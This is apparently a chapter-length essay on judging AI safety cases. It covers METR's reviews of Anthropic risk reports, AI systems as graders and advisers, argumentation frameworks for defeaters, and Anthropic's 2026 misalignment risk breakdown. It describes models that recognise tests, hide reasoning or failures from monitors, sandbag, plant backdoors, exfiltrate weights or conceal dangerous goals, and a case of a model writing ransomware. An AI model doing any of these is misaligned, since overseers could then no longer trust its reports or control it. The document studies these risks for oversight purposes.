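1. If the reviewer reports that the risk is low, the reviewer believes it.
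2. If the reviewer believes it, the evidence the reviewer saw supports it.
3. If that evidence supports it, it is true.

Money and control over the text are relevant to premise 1, and the reviewer's skill is relevant to premise 2. Premise 3 depends largely on the developer, because a skilled and honest reviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer has not shown them the important evidence.

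### The terms of METR's reviews

The evaluation organisation METR has assessed Anthropic's models and risk reports on terms that differed between projects. The table below starts with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The terms for May 2026 come from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and the September terms come from a summary by METR (2026). The October terms come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The November terms come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

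| Published | Subject | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Review before publication; no changes |
| May 2026 | Automated research | Private supplement, survey questions, correspondence | Redaction and a general veto; used neither |
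| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could edit the text; METR approved the final version |
| October 2026 | Misalignment | The internal risk report only | Redaction and a veto; used neither |
| November 2026 | AI's effect on the speed of research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction, which METR could disclose |

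METR took no payment for the September and November work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

If a company can veto reviews but blocks only unfavourable ones, a published favourable review is as good evidence as it would be without the veto, because the reviewer would have written the same thing. But the veto distorts the overall record, because readers see only favourable reviews. In the May project, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if none appeared. A reviewer who expects a veto may also soften the text. METR's May review was openly critical, which is some evidence that METR did not soften it. METR said then that it wanted future terms to allow redaction but not a veto.

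Redaction mattered more, because in November Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. This was not typical of METR's earlier work. In 2025, METR judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted.

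Even with good access, a reviewer may have to rely on what the developer says. In 2025 METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's assessment. One concerned the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out, so a transcript without any offers little reassurance. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

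METR's question exposed a real error, and a record of finding errors is a reason to trust a reviewer. But Anthropic's first answer was wrong, and METR had limited means of checking the others. It arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time of publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing went into successive models. On such points METR's opinion is partly an argument from Anthropic's authority, so agreement between the two counts for less than agreement between independent witnesses.

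In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and bars them from holding shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic still chooses which evaluators to admit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

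### A sound conclusion with an inadequate argument

It matters whether a reviewer endorsed a report's argument or only its conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

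The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. This was itself an argument from expert opinion. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR found several faults:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it.
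- Five respondents at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
- The survey told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule a danger level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
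- METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately.

In the original version of its review, METR also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had reported that none of the five participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

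The reasoning also had a gap that better survey answers would not have closed. Anthropic inferred that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, for example if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It thought this likely but had not investigated it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. By saying so, METR itself answered the critical question about whether the claim fell within its field of expertise.

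These objections undercut Anthropic's inference but do not rebut its conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds, mainly its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Reporting only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit that the safety case had failed as an argument.

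### When developer and reviewer disagree

In November METR reviewed the same topic in Anthropic's next risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

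Readers could see little of the evidence on either side. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

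The two organisations' estimates were therefore much closer than their public statements implied. Much of their disagreement was about how to describe a borderline estimate. An outsider who read only Anthropic's statement could not have known this, and might have thought METR had found evidence the company had missed.

METR's separate measurement was also uncertain. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Brinsa, the METR team was not unanimous in its overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled.

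When both sides rely on private evidence, a reader has no good basis for splitting the difference, but can ask which claims are still usable as premises. Both organisations accept that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so that claim has the support of both, though not independent support. The claim that the models had not crossed the threshold is less usable. METR did not have to prove a crossing to defeat it. If a competent reviewer has seen the private figures and finds a crossing plausible, that is enough reason not to use the claim as a premise, especially since an early warning is meant to prompt action before anyone is certain.

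A reader can also consider what each party stands to gain, but this is hard to judge when a party has conflicting incentives. Anthropic later stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies seldom exaggerate their own dangers, which makes the admission credible. However, investors may welcome news that a company's research is speeding up, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to mention every serious risk.

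### The case for open evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Evaluators should therefore publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still accept premise 1 above on trust, but could examine premise 2 themselves.

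Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety work to try it themselves. Scientists outside the companies, who would gain less from rapid development than the companies' employees do, could join the discussion. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators are good. She thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying safety cases, because companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence.

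Her point about judging evaluators matters because approval from a lenient reviewer is very weak evidence. Suppose a reader gives a safety case a 50% chance of being sound. A strict reviewer approves 80% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones, so approval raises the chance to 80%. A lenient reviewer approves 95% of sound cases and 80% of unsound ones, so approval raises it only to about 54%. Both reviewers would publish the same verdict, and a reader without the evidence could hardly tell which kind of reviewer had approved the case.

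Cotra (2026) read METR's November assessment as an outsider, having neither worked on it nor seen the redacted parts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. By her description, Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for this threshold. Progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. She could judge the first condition partly from the published index. METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI were redacted, so she had to trust METR's judgment on the second.

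The main objection is that publishing the evidence may be dangerous. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. If rapid progress is the danger, publishing that information could increase it. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where they are relying on its judgement. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and says that METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated an earlier incident.

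A developer could instead show the evidence to a second body that keeps it confidential. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons wrote to Anthropic in November 2026 about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to give the committee either the unredacted assessment or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

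The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and recommends ways to close each. One is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Another is the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, without which a public body can verify only what a company chooses to show it. The committee observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when a company and a public body reach different conclusions. It wants new legislation and suggests that Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

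Giving reviewers access does not ensure that anyone acts on their findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent organisations. For 154 of the 179 findings that indicated a significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so this is weak evidence that they ignored them. But a developer that cites an outside review as reassurance in a safety case should explain what it did about the reviewer's objections, and for most of these findings the public record does not show this.

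### AI systems as graders

Developers and reviewers now also rely on the judgement of AI systems. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an AI system read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. No team of people could read as many transcripts, but relying on an AI system adds an inference to the argument, from "the AI system found no problem" to "there was no problem".

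How much is lost at that step depends on two error rates: the share of failures the grader misses and the share of good transcripts it wrongly flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a failure, and the grader catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the good transcripts.

1. It flags 80 real failures and 198 good transcripts, or 278 in all. Only about 29% of its flags are correct.
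2. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them. The estimated failure rate is (0.0278 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), which is 1%, the true rate.
3. Now suppose that a new model hides its failures better, so that the grader catches only 40% of them. It flags 238 transcripts, and the same correction gives about 0.5%, half the true rate.

The correction is deductive, but it depends on the premise that the grader's error rates on the new model are the same as those the analyst measured earlier. Measuring them again requires transcripts whose failures are already known. In 2025 METR considered using its own examples of misbehaviour to test Anthropic's monitors. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided that it would learn little, because the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models deliberately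 trained to misbehave or on incidents that people had identified.

### AI systems as advisers

Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework for safety cases distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the framework adds a fourth argument, deference, in which people accept the judgement of credible AI advisers that a system is safe.

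A safety case that relies on an AI adviser uses Walton's scheme for argument from expert opinion, with the AI system as the expert. An AI adviser suits the scheme better than a human in one respect, because a developer can build a long track record for it by testing it on thousands of past questions. But the developer can only test it on questions whose answers people already know, and needs its advice on questions they cannot answer. Trusting the adviser on those questions requires a further argument from analogy.

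The harder difficulty arises when the adviser's own trustworthiness is in question. Claude reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, which concerns the risks from Claude models. Any reassurance from such a review about Claude's goals would depend on this argument:

- Claude judges that Claude models have no dangerous goals.
- Claude's judgement on this question is honest.
- Therefore Claude models have no dangerous goals.

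A reader who doubted the conclusion would have the same reason to doubt the second premise, because a model with dangerous goals would have an incentive to conceal them. Even a valid version of the argument therefore cannot persuade anyone who was not already convinced.

Bayes's theorem gives the same result. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being trustworthy. A trustworthy model would approve the assessment with probability 0.8, since it might find real faults in it, while a deceptive one would approve it with probability 0.95. After an approval, the chance that the model is trustworthy falls slightly, to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.095), or about 88%. If a deceptive model imitated a trustworthy one perfectly, the chance would stay at 90%.

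Criticism from the same model can still be useful. If Claude points out that a percentage is wrong or that a test left out a type of task, a person can check the objection without trusting Claude. Anthropic can therefore use the model to look for defeaters, provided nobody treats a short list of objections as a sign of safety, since a deceptive model could report ten minor faults and leave out the serious one. The circularity also arises only when the model's honesty is in doubt. Someone worried only about outsiders misusing Claude would have less reason to dismiss its opinion of the safeguards.

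One proposed way round this difficulty is for the developer to use an older, weaker model as the adviser, on the grounds that it is not capable of sophisticated deception. The developer then needs separate evidence that the model is incapable of it, and a weaker adviser will also miss more problems. If each generation of models instead approves the next, the doubts about the successive approvals add up, as Adams's bound describes.

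Consulting several models helps if they fail independently. Copies of one model offer little independence because they share any flaws from training. Models from different companies are better, but they may have learned from much of the same text and so make the same mistakes. In a proposal called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. Debate requires the true position to be easier to defend than the false one. Researchers would have to test this on questions whose answers they know.

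The most secure remedy is to ask the adviser for something that people can check without trusting the adviser, such as a proof that a small, separate program can verify. No such proof is available for most questions in a safety case, but the adviser can still suggest an experiment for people to run and interpret themselves.

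## Objections, replies and what is left standing

A safety case under review soon draws objections, replies, and further objections to those replies. Someone then has to work out which of the original arguments still hold. Rushby wants people to settle every disputed premise first, so he rejects defeasible logic for the final verdict. When some disputes are still open, reviewers need a rule for judging conflicting arguments.

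### Dung's rule

Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) proposed the standard rule for deciding which arguments survive objections. It starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. The framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Once the list is complete, the content of the arguments has no further effect on which ones survive.

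To decide which arguments to accept, a cautious reasoner builds the grounded set:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Add every argument whose attackers all come under attack from arguments already accepted.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends in this way. The grounded set is the smallest S for which F(S) = S.

Suppose a debate about a model consists of three arguments:

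- A: The model behaved well in all its tests, so it is safe.
- B: The model recognises tests, so its good behaviour in them does not show that it is safe.
- C: The model behaves the same when researchers remove the signs of testing, so its ability to recognise tests makes no difference.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the first round accepts C. C attacks A's only attacker, B, so the second round adds A. A third round adds nothing, so the grounded set is {A, C}. C has restored A, an effect usually called reinstatement (*On Looking for Local Expansion Invariants in Argumentation Semantics*, 2018).

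Now suppose a critic adds an argument that attacks C:

- D: The researchers removed only the signs they knew about, and the model may rely on others.

The first round accepts D. The second adds B, because D attacks C, B's only attacker. A drops out because C was its only defence. The grounded set is {B, D}, although nobody has found a new fault in A. A good answer to D would restore A.

The result changes if D is a second experiment, in which the model behaved worse once the signs of testing were gone. C and D then contradict each other, so each attacks the other. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty. Dung also defines more permissive sets, the largest that can defend all their own members, and here there are two, {A, C} and {B, D}. His example is a pair of arguments about Richard Nixon: he was probably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and he was probably not one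 because he was a Republican. A developer could correctly say that {A, C} is consistent and answers every objection to it, but the same is true of {B, D}. The grounded set suits a release decision better because it excludes A as long as A depends on picking one of two conflicting experiments.

In another respect the rule is lenient, because an argument stands if nobody has attacked it. Dung imagines two people from countries at war who blame each other's governments for blocking peace talks, since neither government recognises the other. One wins by adding that the other's government is a terrorist government. It stands only because the exchange ends there, and nobody has checked whether it is true. Similarly, A would stand in a safety case whose reviewers had never heard of evaluation awareness. *HOFA semantics* points out that judging which arguments survive a given set of attacks is only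 one part of reasoning with arguments. People also have to construct the arguments and find the attacks.

### Where an objection may land

Prakken's system of strict and defeasible rules, ASPIC+, adds some of what Dung left out. It builds arguments from premises and rules, and an argument's structure determines where other arguments can attack it. *Two forms of minimality in ASPIC+* (2017) explains that premises are also divided into axioms, which are beyond dispute, and ordinary premises, which people can challenge.

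In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, Modgil and Prakken (2018) set out which parts of an argument an objection may attack and when the attack succeeds. They call a successful attack a defeat.

| Part of the argument | Can an objection attack it? | Can a weaker objection succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | No | – |
| Ordinary premise | Yes | No |
| Premise assumed only for lack of evidence against it | Yes | Yes |
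| Defeasible step | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion of a defeasible step | Yes | No |
| Strict step or its conclusion | No | – |

Strict steps are immune to attack because the truth of their premises guarantees their conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with a premise or with a defeasible step earlier in the argument. Modgil and Prakken add that, according to formal results, allowing attacks on strict steps violates basic rationality conditions for argumentation systems.

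The deductive version of the refusal argument, for example, has the premises that the model refused every criminal request in a test, and that if it refuses throughout the test, it will refuse all such requests in use. Suppose a user then gets the model to write ransomware. In ASPIC+, this incident does not attack the conclusion directly. But *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) notes that the system's strict rules must also work in reverse. If the model refused throughout the test but failed to refuse in use, it follows strictly that the second premise is false, so the incident defeats that premise. In the original, defeasible version, the same incident attacks the conclusion directly.

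A reviewer who rejects the conclusion of a deductive step has to say which premise is doubtful, which is the discipline deductivists want.

The last column of the table matters when a developer replies to an objection. Given one argument that Tweety flies because birds fly, and another that Tweety does not fly because penguins don't, people compare the two and prefer the more specific one. An undercutting defeater needs no such comparison. In an example of Pollock's, an object looks red, so it is presumably red, but then someone notices a red light shining on it. The light is a reason not to infer the object's colour from its appearance, though it is no evidence that the object is some other colour. Modgil and Prakken argue that letting the original argument win by being stronger would contradict what the undercutter has established. Argument B works like the red light, so thousands more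 clean tests would make A look stronger without answering B. To answer B, the developer needs an argument such as C.

Making the step deductive can change this. If the developer adds the ordinary premise that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, B attacks that premise and succeeds unless it is the weaker of the two. A developer could therefore keep the argument by ranking the premise above B, even though the doubt hasn't changed. ASPIC+ does not prevent this because it takes the ranking as given, as *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) makes clear in restating it. Reviewers could prevent it by classifying the premise as an assumption made for lack of contrary evidence, which B would defeat whatever the ranking.

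### Eliminative argumentation

In Dung's framework, an argument has the same status after an objection to it has been answered as it had before anyone thought of the objection. Many engineers would trust the argument more once the objection had been answered. Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds on this intuition. People writing a safety case list the reasons why a claim might be false, the evidence misleading or an inference mistaken, and then try to eliminate each one. Confidence grows as they eliminate doubts, and they can report it as a count, such as eight doubts eliminated out of ten. Engineers have used the method's notation for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams.

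Barrett and colleagues leave open whether eliminating a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. Under probability theory, the answer appears to depend on whether the earlier estimate allowed for the doubt. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a model is safe and assigns 5 of the other 20 percentage points to the possibility that the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. An experiment that rules this out raises the confidence to 0.80/0.95, or about 84%. If the developer had never considered the possibility, learning of it should lower the estimate, and ruling it out may only return the estimate to 80%.

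The method's weakness is that the ten in "eight out of ten" counts only the doubts people thought of, so others may remain even after all ten are eliminated. Reviewers can roughly estimate how many doubts they have missed, using the method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 doubts and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's doubts. If that reviewer's 15 are also half of all doubts, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about 5 are missing.

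This estimate assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all doubts are equally easy to find. Reviewers with similar training tend to notice the same problems, so their lists overlap more and the estimated total is too low. The estimate also leaves out any doubt that neither reviewer could have thought of.

### Defeaters in a frontier AI case

In a February 2025 study, Barrett and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 procedure for defeaters to part of the cyberattack safety case. Because developers want their own system to pass, the review also involves people outside the team, much as a trial relies on a prosecutor to argue against a defence lawyer whom nobody expects to be impartial. The developer's team first criticises its own draft. Colleagues who did not work on it then look for faults, followed by outsiders, and the team revises the case after each round. In another field,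 an outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

They also provide a checklist for these reviewers. One item is circular reasoning, as when the designers of a capability test assumed from the start that AI systems lack the capability. Another is a word that changes meaning between claims. For example, a high-level claim may use "uplift", the help an AI system gives attackers, more strictly than the claims below it.

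While a defeater is under investigation, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. There are three ways to deal with it:

- The team refutes the defeater, and the original argument stands again.
- The team finds that the defeater is correct, or "sustains" it, and has to change the system or the argument.
- After any such changes, the team accepts what is left as a residual doubt, if the remaining risk is small enough.

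The procedure can be illustrated with two defeaters of the claim about detecting a new kind of attack and shutting the system down within seven days. The first is that some new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks, although part of the argument is that monitoring detects every such attack within one day. The second is evidence that managers under pressure to keep a system running do not follow the shutdown procedure. If the team sustained the first defeater, it could make the model less capable of new kinds of attack and test it again. If it sustained the second, it could put an independent body in charge of the shutdown decision.

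Barrett and colleagues think the monitoring defeater is quite likely to be correct. To show what accepting a doubt involves, they suppose that only a minor part of it remains, that detection might be late. The team must then judge how likely late detection is and how much harm it could do. But the safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee what a new kind of attack will look like, so the team has no good way to estimate the risk it would be accepting, and Assurance 2.0 gives no method for doing so. Barrett and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other unforeseen dangers from AI, and suggest arguing instead that the system and its surroundings could withstand an attack that nobody predicted.

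The team also has to decide where to begin. Barrett and colleagues recommend this order:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument.
2. Continue with those that would require the largest changes, because such changes could make work on smaller points useless.
3. Rank the rest by a score.

The score uses three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that the defeater is correct, the rise in confidence if the team refutes it, and the effort of investigating it. With equal weights, the score is

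(probability + rise in confidence) / effort

With made-up values, the monitoring defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 ≈ 1.38 and the shutdown defeater scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85, so the team would investigate the monitoring defeater first.

Because the formula adds the first two numbers, a probable but trivial doubt can outrank a less probable but serious one. With equal effort, a doubt that has a 90% chance of being correct and would raise confidence by only 0.01 ranks above one that has a 30% chance and would raise it by 0.40. Barrett and colleagues warn that the choice of weights strongly affects the ranking and recommend trying several. They also assume that the defeaters are independent, although one experiment may settle two of them.

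To estimate the probabilities, they tried a panel of 50 experts simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini. On 100 questions from a forecasting website, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's own forecasts did. The panel then gave seven of the safety case's eight defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, but only 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to defeat the additional training meant to bring out its abilities. Ten repetitions gave similar figures, but this shows only that the method is consistent, because the simulated experts share whatever mistakes the model makes. The probabilities for the defeaters also can't be checked against known answers, as those for the forecasting questions were.

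Diemert and Weber treat the correctness of a defeater as a matter of degree, so an assessor using their language Certus can have "low" confidence in a doubt that is not very credible but nobody can rule out. This is more realistic than treating every objection as either fatal or harmless. But Certus's built-in averaging rule, which safety case authors can replace, counts defeaters as negative scores, so supporting evidence can outweigh them. For example, five supporting items and one defeater, all rated "certain", average to "high" confidence. If the five items are favourable test results and the defeater is that the model recognises every test, the results should not outweigh it.

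### Searching for doubts

Each of these methods works only on doubts that somebody has raised. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters from published safety arguments to help reviewers think of more. They searched twenty years of literature, but many papers contained only part of a safety case and no defeaters, which left six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two researchers classified the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven categories.

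| Category | What is wrong | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning is faulty | Two one-minute flights used little power, so the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Context | Conditions in use differ from those assumed | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
| Evidence validity | The evidence is unreliable or incomplete | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
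| Requirements | A safety requirement is missing, wrong or unclear | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the radio link |
| Structure | The design has a weak point | There is no backup transmitter |
| Adversaries | Somebody interferes on purpose | An attacker jams the radio signal |
| Uncertainty | Something is unknown or random | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector |

Six arguments are a small sample, and Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They also warn that a fixed list may discourage people from thinking of new kinds of defeater. For example, a reviewer who already knew about evaluation awareness could file it under evidence validity, but the examples in that category, about wind patterns and turbulence, would be unlikely to make other reviewers think of it. The last category includes "unknown unknowns", which acknowledges that the list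 is incomplete but doesn't help reviewers find what is missing. The researchers applied the taxonomy to their own safety case for drone flights and left testing with other users for future work.

The same group had earlier tried to automate the search. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two safety cases one at a time and asked it to list defeaters, without giving it examples or a description of either system. The case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system had 61 claims and 103 defeaters written by people, and the case for a drone's battery had 6 claims and 20 defeaters. Two researchers independently compared the model's answers with the human lists. The model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched over a third, and missed 17 of the 123.

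Many of the defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed challenged an unstated assumption behind a claim. For instance, the collider's protection system monitors a 10 MHz signal, and the human analysts had asked whether another signal of similar frequency could be mistaken for it. GPT-3.5 did not question whether this was the right signal to monitor. This is a serious limitation, because unstated assumptions are what reviewers most need help finding. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models would make the same mistake.

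When the researchers asked for further suggestions on the battery case, the model produced five reasonable defeaters that were missing from the human list. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging birds, which do attack drones. The case therefore had at least 25 defeaters, and the expert who wrote the original list had missed at least a fifth of them. An engineer who had eliminated all 20 on that list could have reported a perfect score in eliminative argumentation. The model also made redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as problems caused by budget constraints. The researchers do not say how many, so it is hard to tell how much checking it took to find the five reasonable ones.

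### Defeater cards and padded lists

Reviewers also need to know what happened to each doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including who found it, which assumptions it rests on, why somebody dismissed it and what risk remains. The paper turns these criteria into a standard form for recording what the defeater is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded.

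The worked examples are cards for a drone and for a molecular circuit made of DNA. The drone's safety case assumed that combining several sensors makes obstacle detection more reliable. The card records that poorly calibrated sensors can all be wrong together, in which case combining them makes the error worse. It also records a remedy, keeping the camera from pointing near the sun, but notes that some drones cannot do this and that several sensors could still degrade at once. A later reviewer can therefore see that the remedy deals with only part of the problem, which a diagram with the doubt crossed out would not show.

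The cards also discourage vague doubts. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate. They have not yet tested whether reviewers who use the cards find more faults, and the cards take considerable time to fill in.

They also warn of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a safety case look well tested without challenging it. Suppose a developer has eliminated eight of ten doubts, and the remaining two are serious. The developer can add twenty trivial doubts, eliminate them all, and report that 93% of doubts (28 of 30) have been eliminated instead of 80%, though the system is no safer. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for strategically omitting, misclassifying or selecting defeaters to make a safety case look robust.

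A standard form does not stop a developer from padding the list of doubts, since the form is as easy to fill in for a trivial doubt as for a serious one. Gohar and colleagues suggest automatic searches of logs and past failures, assessment by outsiders, and formal criteria for when a list is complete. Padding gains nothing in Dung's framework, because a trivial objection and its answer do not change the status of any other argument. If a serious doubt attacks the main argument and nobody has answered it, the main argument fails, however many other doubts the developer has eliminated.

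## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, step by step

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers three catastrophic dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is the most formal and is structured like a safety case, with eight numbered claims supporting an overall verdict that the risk is "low".

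The danger it addresses is that an AI model working inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic concentrates on two models it had on 15 July 2026. One is Claude Mythos 5, and the other is Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's own staff use. It lists eight pathways to harm, which fall into pairs:

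| Target | What the model might do |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Quietly do less than its best across many projects, or undermine particular ones |
| Future models | Plant backdoors in code to help a later misaligned model, or poison that model's training data |
| Control over itself | Copy its weights to outside computers and run there, or keep running inside Anthropic without anyone knowing |
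| Other organisations | Undermine research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government |

### The deductive skeleton

Let R be the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations in these models, after safeguards have prevented what they can. Anthropic breaks R down in three steps:

1. R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered). Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI system caused it on purpose. All other misalignment is naturally emerging, and the harm from it is covered if it comes through one of the eight pathways and uncovered if it doesn't.
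2. R(covered) = R(known) + R(unknown and pervasive) + R(unknown and context-dependent). Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it probably exists. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it needs conditions so narrow that tests could miss them.
3. Each of the three covered terms is a product: the probability that such misalignment occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents.

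thezvi calls these splits accounting identities, which are true by definition, but doubts that they help much, because nobody knows how to measure the terms. The additions at least need no assumption of independence, since expected values always add, provided that each harm counts under only one heading. Anthropic considers only "severe" unknown misalignment, and this leaves nothing out. "Severe" means able to contribute to one of the listed pathways, and covered risk is by definition risk through those pathways.

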